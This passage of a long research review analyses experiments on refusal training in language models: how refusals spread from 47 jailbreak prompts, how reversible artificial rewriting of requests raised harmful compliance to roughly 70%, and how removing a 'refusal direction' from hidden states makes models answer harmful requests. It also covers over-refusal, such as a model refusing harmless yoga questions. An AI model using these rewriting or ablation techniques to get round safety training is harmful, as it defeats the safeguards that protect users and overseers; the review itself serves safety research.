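| Mistral | 12% | 86% | 96% | 57% | 0.14 to 0.43 |
| Qwen | 29% | 74% | 87% | 26% | 0.20 to 0.37 |

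Refusals rose by an average of between 45 and 74 percentage points on test prompts that none of the models had trained on, which is a lot of generalisation from 47 examples and very small adapters. But refusals fell steeply as prompts became less similar to the training set. Llama refused almost all of the closest prompts and only about a fifth of the most distant ones.

The ball model predicts that refusals drop suddenly at distance ε. The fitted curve could show such a drop, because z_L and z_R can coincide, but in this table they are well apart. Llama's refusals start to decline at 0.04 and don't level out until 0.47, so no single radius can describe the decline. Balls of different sizes around different training prompts might still produce this pattern, because averaging sudden drops at different distances gives a slope. Wang and colleagues take their results as support for the assumption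 in the setting they tested. The results support the looser idea that protection weakens with distance, but they are not good evidence for a sharp boundary.

The decline also depends on the embedding. The next table gives the refusal rates on the near and far plateaus for all three embeddings. The brackets give the advantage of the best non-constant shape over a constant rate, and in some cells that shape is not the one with the plateaus. The advantage is a difference in WAIC, a score that estimates how well a fitted curve would predict new data. By a common convention, a difference above 2 is substantial evidence.

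| Model | Spectral | Last token | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 100% → 22% (5,507) | 89% → 49% (738) | 93% → 52% (877) |
| Mistral | 96% → 57% (3,667) | 90% → 68% (841) | 86% → 58% (6.7) |
| Qwen | 87% → 26% (5,391) | 80% → 46% (619) | 74% → 44% (110) |

Refusals fall with distance from the training prompts in every cell, which is the best evidence that the effect isn't specific to one way of summarising a prompt. The size of the fall varies widely.

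These statistics overstate the evidence. The fit assumes that all prompts at the same distance have the same chance of a refusal, so it treats ten replies to each of nearly 2,900 prompts as almost 29,000 independent observations. In practice, a model may refuse one prompt all ten times and never refuse another at the same distance. In the extreme case where all ten replies to each prompt agree, the advantage over a constant would shrink to about a tenth of the figures shown. Most of the results would still hold easily, but Mistral's 6.7 would fall below 1. The test prompts also aren't independent of each other, since most came from the same few dozen neighbourhoods.

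### More training and a higher rank

Wang and colleagues also ran a coarser sweep of 12 training runs, using ranks 1 and 2 and between 200 and 1,600 exposures. Mistral's mean refusal rate rose by 2 percentage points at the low end of the sweep and 74 at the high end, and Llama's rose by between 4 and 51. Qwen's rose by at most 2 points until 800 exposures, but by about 45 at 1,600. The researchers chose the runs for the full analysis from the settings where they judged the gain had levelled off.

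The published curves therefore describe heavily trained models. The sweep reports only average gains, so it doesn't show whether further training spreads the refusals further or only strengthens them near the training prompts. In the ball model, this means we don't know whether ε is fixed for a given model or grows with the number of exposures.

Each model also has a full set of results at rank 2. Only Qwen had the same number of exposures at both ranks, and its mean refusal rate after training rose from 74% at rank 1 to 83% at rank 2. Its near plateau rose from 87% to 98% and its far plateau from 26% to 32%. These increases can't be attributed to rank alone, because α stayed at 32 and doubling the rank therefore halved the adapter's scale α/r. Llama and Mistral had half as many exposures at rank 2, so the effect of rank can't be isolated for them either.

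The rank-2 runs are more useful as a check on the main result. With the spectral embedding, the plateaus were 98% and 21% for Llama and 90% and 56% for Mistral, close to the rank-1 figures despite the different settings. But every run used the same 47 prompts and the same random seed, which controls the order of the training examples, among other things, so the rank-2 runs are not independent replications. A different seed or set of prompts could give a different curve.

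### Is the spread only local?

After training, Mistral refused 57% of the prompts most distant from the training set, compared with 12% of all test prompts before training. Unless the original model already refused distant prompts far more often than the rest, training made it much more likely to refuse them, so the refusals did not spread only locally.

The results for Llama and Qwen fit the claim better, but only with the spectral embedding. With that embedding, their refusal rates on the most distant prompts level off at 22% and 26%, slightly below their original averages of 30% and 29%, so training may not have affected those prompts. With the other two embeddings, the rates level off at between 44% and 52%, well above the original averages. Whether refusals failed to reach distant prompts in these two models therefore depends on which embedding is used to measure distance.

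The comparison with an average is itself a makeshift. What we want to know is the gain from training at each distance,

gain(z) = p_after(z) − p_before(z),

but Wang and colleagues fitted their curves to p_after(z) alone. Their plots show the original refusal rates alongside, but the fits and the evidence against a constant don't use them. Suppose the original Llama refused 45% of the prompts near the training set and 20% of those far from it. Some of the decline after training would then have existed before anyone trained the model. The gain would still be 55 points near the training set and 2 points far from it, so the conclusion would survive in this example. In a case where training added 30 points everywhere, however, the final curve would slope just as the original one did, and a fit to the final rate would report dependence on distance although the gain had none.

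There is good evidence that refusals after training are more common near the training prompts. Training probably also increased refusals more there than elsewhere, because refusal rates near those prompts level off close to 100% and the original rates were low. The claim that training increased refusals only near those prompts is doubtful for Llama and Qwen and probably false for Mistral.

### What distance may stand in for

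Every run used the same 47 training prompts, so each test prompt's distance from the training data was fixed, and the experiment could only compare different prompts. Anything else that differs between near and far prompts, such as topic, length or style, could therefore have caused the decline. For example, if the training prompts cover hacking requests well and requests for medical records poorly, the medical records requests will tend to be further away, but a model may also find them harder to recognise as harmful whatever it trained on.

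Wang and colleagues picked training prompts from the most crowded parts of WildJailbreak, so prompts close to the training set are also typical of the collection, while distant ones are unusual. Instead of refusals spreading locally from the training prompts, models might learn to refuse typical jailbreak prompts from almost any 47 examples. Retraining without the examples from one neighbourhood would help to settle this. Refusals should decrease mostly in that neighbourhood if they spread locally, but change little there if models learn to refuse typical prompts.

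The spectral embedding has a separate problem. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) studied how the first token's hidden state grows far longer than the other tokens' in the middle layers of language models, often by a factor of a hundred or more. They proved that a table of hidden states with one such giant row must have a dominant singular value. In practice, its leading singular vector points almost exactly along that row. Their models included Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, close relatives of two of the models here.

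This matters because the first token carries no information about the prompt. The fixed chat format starts every prompt with the same token, and that token can't draw on anything after it. Averaging over layers is unlikely to remove the effect, since *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that in Qwen3-4B the giant hidden state keeps nearly the same direction across layers and inputs. If the same happens here, the spectral embedding is mostly a constant, and the differences between prompts come from the small combined contribution of all the other tokens. That contribution would tend to grow with the number of tokens, so the spectral distance could partly measure length.

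A smaller technical worry is that a singular vector can point in either of two opposite directions, and the rule for choosing between them is unstable, according to a footnote about another experiment in the paper. A wrong choice could put two nearly identical prompts at opposite ends of the scale. These problems make the sharpest curves hard to interpret, though they don't prove that the curves are artefacts. The last-token and averaged embeddings are safer to rely on because they use only the last layer, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that token lengths even out again in the late layers. The declines with these two embeddings are real but more modest.

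### Refusing a style

The fine-tuned models had not broken down. In the main runs, their accuracy on 200 MMLU questions changed by at most 2 percentage points, or four questions. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, changed by less than 5%. The models refused at most one of 30 plain harmless prompts. These checks rule out a collapse like the one Mou and colleagues saw when they trained all of Mistral's weights on safety data alone.

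Wang and colleagues conclude that over-refusal does not confound their result, but 30 plain, harmless prompts can't establish that. The sample is so small that a model that refused 15% of such prompts would still produce one refusal or none in about one test out of twenty. The more serious problem is that the harmless prompts were plain, while all the harmful ones were elaborate, so a model that had learned to refuse anything written like a jailbreak would pass this test perfectly.

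*WildTeaming at Scale* gives good reason to suspect this, because it reports the same effect with the same kind of data. The paper fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on a large set of ordinary instructions plus different parts of WildJailbreak. When the only safety data was elaborate harmful prompts, the model refused 54.8% of harmless prompts in the elaborate style, up from 0.8% without any safety data. Its refusals of plain harmless prompts fell slightly, from 8.4% to 7.2%. When the training data also included elaborate harmless prompts with helpful answers, the model refused only 2.8% of harmless prompts in that style and still resisted almost all the harmful ones.

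The 47-prompt experiment had no harmless examples in its training data, and the only harmless prompts in its tests were plainly worded. Much of the refusal it measured could therefore be a response to elaborate wording rather than to harm. This would especially change how to interpret Mistral's plateau on the most distant test prompts. Those prompts are still elaborate jailbreaks, so a model that had learned to refuse the style would refuse many of them without recognising the harm in any. It would also wrongly refuse harmless prompts written in that style. The same dataset has tens of thousands of elaborate harmless prompts, and running a few hundred of them through the fine-tuned models would have tested this with little compute.

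### Other evidence that similarity matters

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* also provides evidence that closeness to the training data affects refusals. It reports that fine-tuned models refused harmless phrases from harmful training queries less often as rewording made the phrases less similar to those queries.

Similarity may also affect how models lose refusals. In *Why LLM safety guardrails collapse after fine-tuning*, published in 2026, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues compared the data used for a model's refusal training with the data used to fine-tune it later for other purposes. Models lost more of their refusals when the two datasets had similar representations. One explanation is that refusal training changes how a model responds in a particular region of its representation space, and later training in the same region overwrites the change. That would fit the view that refusals are local,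 though not necessarily with sharp boundaries. It would also mean that a developer could weaken a model's refusals with harmless data that merely resembled the safety data. But datasets with similar representations can share topics, formats and styles, so this result, like the 47-prompt experiment, doesn't show which of these similarities the model responds to.

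## What rewording does to a prompt's internal representation

The distance experiment compared different prompts, so it couldn't show how rewording a single prompt changes its embedding. Wang and colleagues studied this separately by changing the text of prompts and recording how the embeddings moved in seven models, from GPT-2 (0.12 billion parameters) to OLMo-3.1 (32 billion). They did no fine-tuning and generated no replies.

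The experiment used 13 changes. Six alter a request by turning it into a direct question or by asking for the answer as a tutorial, in markdown, in French, in brief or with a disclaimer. Another six undo these changes, and the last is a rule-based rewriting that restores the original text when applied twice. Of the first six, only the direct question resembles the rewordings in the past-tense experiments, while the others mostly change what the answer should look like.

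### A scale and a shift

For each change, Wang and colleagues looked for one rule that would take the embedding x of any original prompt to the embedding y of its reworded version:

y ≈ αx + b.

Here α is a single number and b is a vector, and both are the same for every prompt. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and one rewording had α = 0.75 and b = (0, 1.5). A prompt at (4, 2) would move to 0.75 × (4, 2) + (0, 1.5) = (3, 3), and one at (8, −2) would move to (6, 0). The prompts would move by (−1, 1) and (−2, 2), so a shift alone could not describe both. The difference between them would go from (4, −4) to (3, −3), which is a quarter shorter but points the same way.

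The researchers fitted α and b on 80% of the prompt pairs and tested them on the rest. They scored each fit by

R² = 1 − Σ‖y − ŷ‖² / Σ‖y − ȳ‖²,

where ŷ is the predicted embedding and ȳ is the average embedding of the reworded test prompts. A perfect prediction scores 1. Guessing the average every time scores 0, and anything worse is negative.

The main results use hidden states taken after the first layer and averaged over all tokens. The held-out R², averaged over the 13 changes, was between 0.81 and 0.90, depending on the model. A shift without scaling reached 0.54 to 0.71. Giving each coordinate its own scale added 0.07 for GPT-2 and less than 0.01 for the other models.

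Wang and colleagues also tried maps that mix coordinates through a matrix of rank 4 or 16. These maps are fitted to embeddings the model has already produced, and are not LoRA adapters inside it. The rank-4 maps scored below 0 in all seven models, and the rank-16 maps never scored above 0.06. They attribute this to overfitting, which is plausible because a rank-4 map for Llama has 36,864 parameters and some of the changes had only 40 training pairs. A rank-4 matrix also can't reproduce uniform scaling, because it keeps the differences between prompts in only four dimensions. The poor scores therefore don't show that rewording is a scale and a shift, since a more complex rule might fit better with more data.

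The simple rule may fit so well just because each prompt's vector is an average over its tokens. Suppose a prompt has 12 tokens with an average vector of (4, 2), and a rewording adds four tokens with an average of (0, 6). The new average is (12 × (4, 2) + 4 × (0, 6)) / 16 = (3, 3), as in the example above. Adding the same four tokens to any 12-token prompt gives α = 12/16 and b = (0, 1.5). If attention has barely changed the hidden states by the end of the first layer, a request for a French answer would produce a good fit because it adds the same few words each time, even if the model did not represent the two prompts as having the same meaning.

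The regularity also can't be a product of refusal training. GPT-2 and the two Pythia models in the experiment are text predictors that were never trained to refuse, and Pythia-410m had the highest R².

### Undoing and combining rewordings

If a rewording scales and shifts embeddings, undoing it should shift them back. Solving y = αx + b for x gives x = y/α − b/α, so the inverse shift should point in the opposite direction to b. Wang and colleagues tested this by measuring the cosine between b and the negated inverse shift, which is 1 when the two directions match. With the first-layer averages, the lowest cosine among the six pairs was 0.887 in OLMo and at least 0.95 in every other model. The cosine ignores length, so the test doesn't show whether the inverse shift has the length the formula predicts.

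Applying a rewording R and then another, L, should give

α_L(α_R x + b_R) + b_L = α_L α_R x + (α_L b_R + b_L).

The experiment included two combined rewordings, in which a request first became a direct question and then asked for markdown or a tutorial. The product of the separate scales came within about 6% of the scale fitted to the combination, and the formula for the shift was more accurate than adding the two shifts. However, a single scale and shift described the combined rewordings much less well than the individual ones, with an R² of about 0.55. People often change several things at once when they rephrase a request, so this lower figure may be a better guide to ordinary paraphrase.

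The result was less clear for the rewriting that undoes itself when applied twice. Wang and colleagues fitted a rotation to this rewriting, and applying that rotation twice should return every embedding to its starting point. On a scale where 1 means a complete return, almost every result was close to 0.5. They didn't measure what an unrelated rotation would score on the same data, so it is hard to say how much structure this represents.

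Freer paraphrases are harder to describe with one rule, which captures only part of how they change a sentence's embedding. In *LAG-XAI*, Mazurets, Barmak and colleagues (2026) used Sentence-BERT, a model that turns sentences into vectors, and fitted a single map of the form Ax + t, where A is a full matrix, to pairs of tweets with the same meaning. The map's errors separated true paraphrases from false ones with an AUC of 0.771, compared with 0.841 for a nonlinear method. (AUC is the probability that a method ranks a random true case above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5.)

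### Why a regular shift doesn't carry refusals over

The pattern becomes unreliable near the end of the network, where the model selects its next word. For the last token's state at the last layer, the worst cosine in the inverse test ranged from 0.77 in Pythia-1B to −0.89 in Qwen. A negative value means that adding a phrase and removing it moved the embedding in partly the same direction. Averages over the last layer's tokens still gave worst cosines of 0.96 for Llama and 0.98 for Mistral, but only 0.43 for OLMo. The sign problem with the spectral embedding can't explain the last-token results, because they don't involve singular vectors.

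A map can predict most of an embedding's movement and still miss the part that affects behaviour. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) gave models the same text under two instructions, such as naming a story's topic and naming its emotion. They fitted increasingly flexible maps from the hidden states under one instruction to those under the other, then put the mapped state into a running model and let it finish its answer. A plain shift explained the largest share of the change in the hidden states, but the more flexible maps brought the answers progressively closer to those the second instruction would have produced. The experiment changed the task rather than the wording of a request, but the same limitation applies to rewording. A map with an R² of 0.90 leaves a tenth of the variation between prompts unexplained, which could include the difference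 between a refusal and an answer.

In terms of the earlier equation, Wang and colleagues measured how rewording moves a prompt's embedding in the original model. Whether a refusal carries over also depends on how the weight update affects the reworded prompt, so a refusal can fail to carry over however regular the effect of rewording is. In the two-number example, suppose refusal training makes a model refuse whenever the first coordinate is above 3.5. The model would refuse the prompt at (4, 2) but comply with its reworded version at (3, 3), even though an exact rule connects the two.

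### Abilities that carry over without refusals

Studying refusals directly requires looking at replies. *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (Li, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) examines replies to text rewritten by artificial rules that can be reversed to recover the original exactly. The rewritten text isn't ordinary language, so models have to learn to read it. Before any training on such text, GPT-4.1 mini answered none of the rewritten test questions correctly. It also gave no harmful answers to rewritten requests, but only because it couldn't understand them.

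Li and colleagues fine-tuned five models on rewritten examples. Most were ordinary tasks, but in the main runs a tenth were harmful requests with harmful answers. They then tested each model on 100 questions from each of three ability tests and on 100 harmful requests that were not in the training data, giving each question and request in both its original and rewritten form. They converted rewritten replies back to English before scoring, and counted a reply as harmful only if two judge models both rated it harmful. The table gives percentages for the fine-tuned models, with the original form first and the rewritten form second.

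| Model | MMLU | Science questions | School maths | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62.7 → 53.0 | 89.0 → 90.0 | 83.0 → 88.0 | 13.3 → 74.3 |
| Llama3-8B | 35.0 → 37.0 | 57.3 → 72.3 | 63.3 → 64.3 | 3.7 → 67.7 |
| Gemma-7B | 36.7 → 28.0 | 78.7 → 65.0 | 54.7 → 55.3 | 18.7 → 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7 → 40.0 | 75.0 → 68.3 | 75.0 → 4.7 | 3.7 → 67.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 32.3 → 29.0 | 75.0 → 68.7 | 52.7 → 54.0 | 80.3 → 78.0 |

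GPT-4.1 mini and Llama3-8B kept most of their ability on rewritten exam questions, but their compliance with harmful requests rose by more than 60 points. Exam questions are a poor match for harmful requests, which mostly ask for open-ended writing, so Li and colleagues also wrote a harmless counterpart to each harmful request. For example, they replaced a request for an article on trafficking endangered species with one for an article on protecting them. Rewriting these harmless prompts lowered success by only 0.7 to 4.4 points across the four models tested, a clearer contrast with the rise in harmful compliance.

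We can learn almost nothing from Mistral about this gap. It already complied with 80.3% of the original harmful requests, so rewording them could have raised the rate by at most 20 points. One of the paper's appendices gives 80.3% as the rate before fine-tuning, but the main results list it for the fine-tuned model. If the main results are right, fine-tuning may have removed many of Mistral's refusals.

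### Removing the harmful training data

The main runs trained the models to answer harmful requests in the rewritten form, so some rise in harmful compliance was to be expected. To check how much of the rise this training explained, Li and colleagues varied ρ, the share of harmful examples in the training data, for Llama3-8B. With no harmful examples (ρ = 0), the model complied with 1.7% of the original requests and 40.3% of the rewritten ones. Compliance with rewritten requests was 67.7% when a tenth of the examples were harmful and 79.7% when a fifth were. The harmful examples therefore made the failure worse but were not necessary for it.

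This run also rules out the simplest form of a rival explanation, that further fine-tuning had weakened the model's refusals in general. If it had, compliance with the original requests should have risen too. In one run, Li and colleagues sorted the replies to rewritten requests and found that 41% complied, 10% refused and 49% were unclear. Refusals were therefore rare even without any harmful training data, and the 40.3% compliance rate doesn't mean that the model refused the rest.

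Differences in the reply format could also have produced the gap. During training, the model wrote out the plain version of an ordinary question before answering it, but it answered harmful requests directly in the rewritten form. When Li and colleagues removed the writing-out step from both kinds of task at ρ = 0, Llama's harmful compliance barely changed, at 41.3%. When they added the step to both, compliance fell to 14.3%. For Gemma-7B, it fell from 49.3% to 20.7%, close to the 17.7% for original requests. The models had evidently kept their refusals, which mostly returned once the request appeared in plain English.

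### The same failure without changing weights

A model can also learn the rewriting from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Li and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet a fixed block of examples, a tenth of them harmful. Gemini's harmful compliance was 2.3% on original requests and 43.0% on rewritten ones, and Claude's was 0.0% and 12.0%. With only harmless examples in the block, the rate on rewritten requests fell to 11% for Gemini but rose to 28% for Claude. Perhaps the harmful examples made Claude, or the filters around it, more cautious, but we can't tell from this experiment.

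Because these runs changed no weights, fine-tuning damage can't explain the failures. A developer's existing refusal training can fail on a form of text that the model has just learned to read. Other models were harder to test. GPT-5.3 Instant gave harmful answers to 1% of the rewritten requests and often refused in ordinary English instead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 returned empty replies marked as refusals, which Li and colleagues attribute to new filtering by the provider. These results show that a deployed system can block such text, but they don't show whether the underlying model's refusals would have carried over.

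### Teaching refusals in one form or the other

The most informative control is a training-time ablation that varies the form in which the model learns refusals. Li and colleagues trained Llama3-8B on the rewriting and added the same set of refusals in either original or rewritten form, keeping everything else the same.

| Training data | Harmful compliance, original | Harmful compliance, rewritten |
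|---|---|---|
| No safety examples | 1.7% | 40.3% |
| Refusals taught on original requests | 1.7% | 38.3% |
| Refusals taught on rewritten requests | 1.0% | 8.3% |

Training a model to refuse the original requests barely helped with rewritten ones, while training on the same refusals with the requests rewritten cut harmful compliance by about four fifths. This rules out a simple shortage of refusal examples as the cause and fits the mismatched-generalisation account of the past-tense failures.

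The original-form refusals may also have had little effect because Llama already refused more than 98% of the original requests. Training changes weights in proportion to the model's errors, and Llama made few errors on these requests. The result shows that more practice on the original form is a poor remedy, but it is weaker evidence about how far refusals would spread from plain requests in a model learning to refuse for the first time, as in the 47-prompt experiment.

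The paper is also unclear about the rest of the training mixture. It labels both refusal runs ρ = 0.1, which elsewhere means 10% harmful answers, but compares them with the run at ρ = 0. The comparison is fair if the refusals replaced the harmful answers. If the harmful answers remained, the right baseline would be 67.7%, and teaching refusals on the original requests would have helped by 29 points. In either case, teaching refusals on rewritten requests would be 30 points better than teaching them on the originals.

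Li and colleagues ran this ablation on one model and did not test it for over-refusal. Its science and maths scores held up on rewritten questions, so it hadn't started refusing all rewritten text. It might still have learned to refuse any rewritten request for an article or a set of instructions. The harmless counterparts they had already written would have been an ideal test of this.

### Where the signal weakens

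Li and colleagues then switched off the adapters in the first eight layers of the fine-tuned Llama models. This did not reduce the model's ability to answer the original questions, but its success at recovering the plain text fell from 85.3% to 2.3%, so the early layers are essential for reading the rewriting. The later adapters matter too, because the model answered 17.3% of rewritten questions correctly when only the early adapters were active, compared with 57.0% when all of them were.

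To test whether the models' hidden states still encoded harm after rewording, the researchers trained a simple classifier on hidden states from plainly worded harmful and harmless requests, then applied it to reworded ones. For plainly worded requests, its AUC was about 0.99 in layers 16 to 20. For reworded requests, it was about 0.50 in the first eight layers, no better than guessing, and rose to about 0.80 in layers 16 to 20. The hidden states still contained information about harm, but it appeared in later layers and was weaker, at least in the form the classifier had learned to detect.

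A run-time experiment suggests that this weakening matters. While the model processed a rewritten harmful request, Li and colleagues replaced some of its internal values with those from the plain version. Harmful compliance fell from 52% to 2% in the model trained at ρ = 0, and from 68% to 8% at ρ = 0.1. The researchers see this as evidence that rewritten requests engage the model's existing safety computation too weakly. But the replacement values encode much about the plain request besides its harmfulness, so the intervention partly amounts to showing the model the plain text. Inserting values from plain harmless requests instead would help separate these effects.

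Even a strong harm signal doesn't guarantee a refusal. In *SafeDepth* (2026), which studies models that skip some layers to save computation, a classifier detected harmful prompts at layer 16 with an AUC of 0.946. For six combinations of prompt and layer, skipping a single later layer still turned a refusal into a harmful answer. *HARC* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, the hidden-state directions for harmfulness and refusal diverge most in the late layers, and proposes that some attacks suppress refusal while the harm signal remains. A rewording could make harm harder to detect, or it could prevent a detected harm from leading to a refusal. Li and colleagues' results suggest that their rewriting makes harm harder to detect, but another kind of paraphrase might work differently.

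### From artificial rewriting to ordinary paraphrase

The compliance rates Li and colleagues measured with artificial rewriting should not carry over to ordinary paraphrase. To check that 100 harmful requests were enough, they added 200 paraphrases of them in normal English. The fine-tuned Llama complied with 3 of the first 100 requests (3%) and 10 of the 200 paraphrases (5%), while GPT-4.1 mini's rate fell from 13% to 8%. Artificial rewriting raised the two models' rates to about 65% and 70%, respectively, over all 300 requests.

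Zhou and colleagues also found that refusals tend to survive ordinary rewording. If each of their five wordings had failed independently, 26% to 58% of the requests would have received a harmful answer in at least one wording, depending on the model. The actual figures were 12% to 28%, so a request refused in one wording was likely to be refused in the others. However, some of this apparent robustness comes from rewordings that softened the request. The judge rated only 82.4% of the indirect questions as keeping the original intent, compared with 91.9% of the English paraphrases.

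Recent models can also base a refusal on evidence that the wording doesn't affect. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) tests models on household tasks that would be dangerous in the scene shown in an image. When a reworded instruction avoided naming the dangerous object, Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra still refused 92–100% of the tasks they had refused before, while GPT-6 Luna refused only 36% and Kimi K3 17%. The stronger models found the object in the image. With a text-only paraphrase, a model has no image to check, so this test is easier than a request disguised as fiction.

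The past-tense results are the main reason to take the artificial rewriting seriously, because those refusals failed in plain English that the models could already read. The lesson from Li and colleagues most likely to apply to plain English is that models may need to be taught to refuse requests in the form where their refusals fail, which also worked for the past tense. To test this for fiction, researchers could train one model to refuse a set of plain requests and another to refuse the same requests written as scenes from novels, then give both models new requests in each form, along with harmless stories.

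## Removing the refusal direction while the model runs

Li and colleagues replaced a model's internal values with those from a plainly worded request. Harmful compliance almost disappeared, but the new values also carried a lot of information besides harm. A narrower ablation removes a single direction from the hidden states while the model runs and leaves the rest in place. Arditi and colleagues introduced this test for refusal in 2024, using 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

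### Finding the direction and removing it

They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the hidden states at the tokens that the chat format adds after the user's message. At a given layer and position, the difference-in-means vector is

r = (average h over the harmful instructions) − (average h over the harmless instructions).

Each combination of layer and position gives a different vector r. Arditi and colleagues tested these candidates on separate prompts and kept the one that best suppressed refusals when removed and best induced them when added, while changing the model's other behaviour little. That vector gives the model's refusal direction.

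Let r̂ be r divided by its own length, so that r̂ has length 1. The product h·r̂ measures how far a hidden state h extends along the direction, and the ablation subtracts exactly that part:

h′ = h − (h·r̂)r̂.

Suppose hidden states had only three numbers, with a harmful average of (5, 5, 2) and a harmless average of (2, 1, 2). Then r = (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, so r̂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). For a harmful prompt at h = (4, 7, 1), h·r̂ = 2.4 + 5.6 = 8, and

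h′ = (4, 7, 1) − 8 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (−0.8, 0.6, 1).

The new state has no component along r̂, because −0.48 + 0.48 = 0, and its third number is unchanged. In this example, the harmful average has a component of 7 along r̂ and the harmless average has a component of 2. Removal sets both to 0, which is only one possible replacement value, so it does not turn a harmful prompt into a typical harmless one. Adding r, however, moves the harmless average exactly onto the harmful one, since (2, 1, 2) + (3, 4, 0) = (5, 5, 2).

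Arditi and colleagues removed the direction at every layer and token, so that no layer could write it back. They added r at only one layer to induce refusals.

### Results on 13 models

Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of the 100 harmful requests in JBB-Behaviors. Removing the direction made them refuse less often and give unsafe answers, according to a search for stock refusal phrases and Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

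A second test used 159 requests from HarmBench. The table gives harmful compliance rates in per cent. In every column except the last, the models ran with their default system prompt (the developer's standing instructions).

| Model | Direction intact | Direction removed | Direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |
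| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |

The Llama-2 results complicate the idea that refusal depends on one direction. Llama-2's system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines. With that prompt in place, the 70-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to only 4.4% of the requests after its refusal direction was removed, so something else in the model's computation must have kept it from answering the rest. Further tests by Arditi and colleagues suggested that the wording of the system prompt doesn't fully explain the contrast with Qwen, and that the two model families may respond to system prompts differently.

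### What the experiment leaves open

Arditi and colleagues describe the direction as necessary and sufficient for refusal. There is strong evidence that it influences refusal, because removing it reduced refusals and adding it increased them, on prompts not used to choose it. But "necessary" is too strong for Llama-2 with its system prompt. Choosing the best of many candidate directions also doesn't show that the others have no effect on refusal.

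We learn even less from this experiment about how a model recognises harm. Removing the refusal direction can stop the model from refusing, but this doesn't show how it detects a harmful request. When the model answers a reworded harmful request, the experiment also can't show whether it failed to recognise the harm or recognised it but didn't refuse, because there is already no refusal to remove.

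The vector r may also contain more than refusal. An average difference picks up everything that separates the two sets of prompts. The harmful instructions came from collections built to test safety, while the harmless ones came from Alpaca, a general set of instructions, so r could also include differences in topic and tone. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of this. In seven models, removing the difference-in-means direction lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, by between 3.0 and 8.3 points.

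### Several refusal directions

Wollschläger and colleagues looked for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They started with a random vector and adjusted it step by step so that removing it would make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones, and adding it would make the model refuse harmless requests. The resulting directions controlled refusal about as well as those found by averaging, or better, and removing them lowered TruthfulQA scores by only 1.8 to 4.4 points.

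The same method found whole regions of refusal directions. The researchers searched for sets of perpendicular vectors b₁, …, b_N such that every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero,

would also work as a refusal direction. With two vectors, these combinations fill the quarter-plane between them, and with more they form a cone. All the models tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, had such cones with up to five dimensions, although more of the sampled directions worked poorly as the dimension rose, especially in small models.

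Removing one direction can affect another even when the two are perpendicular. In the three-number example, u = (0.8, −0.6, 0) is perpendicular to r̂, so removing r̂ leaves the component of h along u at −1 in that layer. The component can still change in later layers, because they mix the numbers nonlinearly. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of two perpendicular refusal directions in real models, the other became weaker in later layers.

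"The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models" uses a stricter test than orthogonality, called representational independence. Two directions are independent in this sense if removing either one leaves the cosine between the hidden state and the other unchanged at every layer examined. Training for this property produced several directions that were nearly independent of the original difference-in-means direction and of each other, though each new one tended to be less effective than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of them together made the model comply with harmful requests more often than removing the difference-in-means direction did. Removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no such gain.

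An optimiser can find a direction that turns refusal on or off even if the model rarely uses it. To check, Wollschläger and colleagues searched for strings of text that would weaken one of the independent directions when added to a prompt. The strings they found got harmful answers 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction itself. Text can therefore weaken that direction, but optimised strings are very different from ordinary rewording. The searches for directions also all used the same target answers and refusals, which the researchers had generated with the original direction, so the new directions may be less distinct than they seem.

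Together, the two papers suggest that changing one direction is often enough to control refusals, even though several directions can affect whether a model refuses. A paraphrase could weaken any of them, so measuring only the difference-in-means direction might miss the cause of a failed refusal.

### Harmfulness as a separate signal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, so a model that no longer refuses a request may still recognise that it is harmful. In Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models, they compared hidden states at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, after the chat format's closing tokens.

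Prompts that a model gets wrong help separate harmfulness from refusal, because the model either accepts a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. At the end of the request, the model's representations of harmful prompts it accepted lay closer to those of other harmful prompts, and its representations of harmless prompts it refused lay closer to those of other harmless ones. At the end of the whole prompt, the representations grouped by the model's behaviour, so accepted harmful prompts lay closer to accepted harmless ones. This suggests that the model represents harmfulness first and settles on refusal over the next few tokens. Removing those tokens also made models refuse harmful requests less often.

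Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from the first position. According to their slides, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either direction could make a model refuse a harmless request, so refusals alone couldn't show that the two did different things. The researchers therefore asked the models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the answer. For a request to make a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction usually left it at "No".

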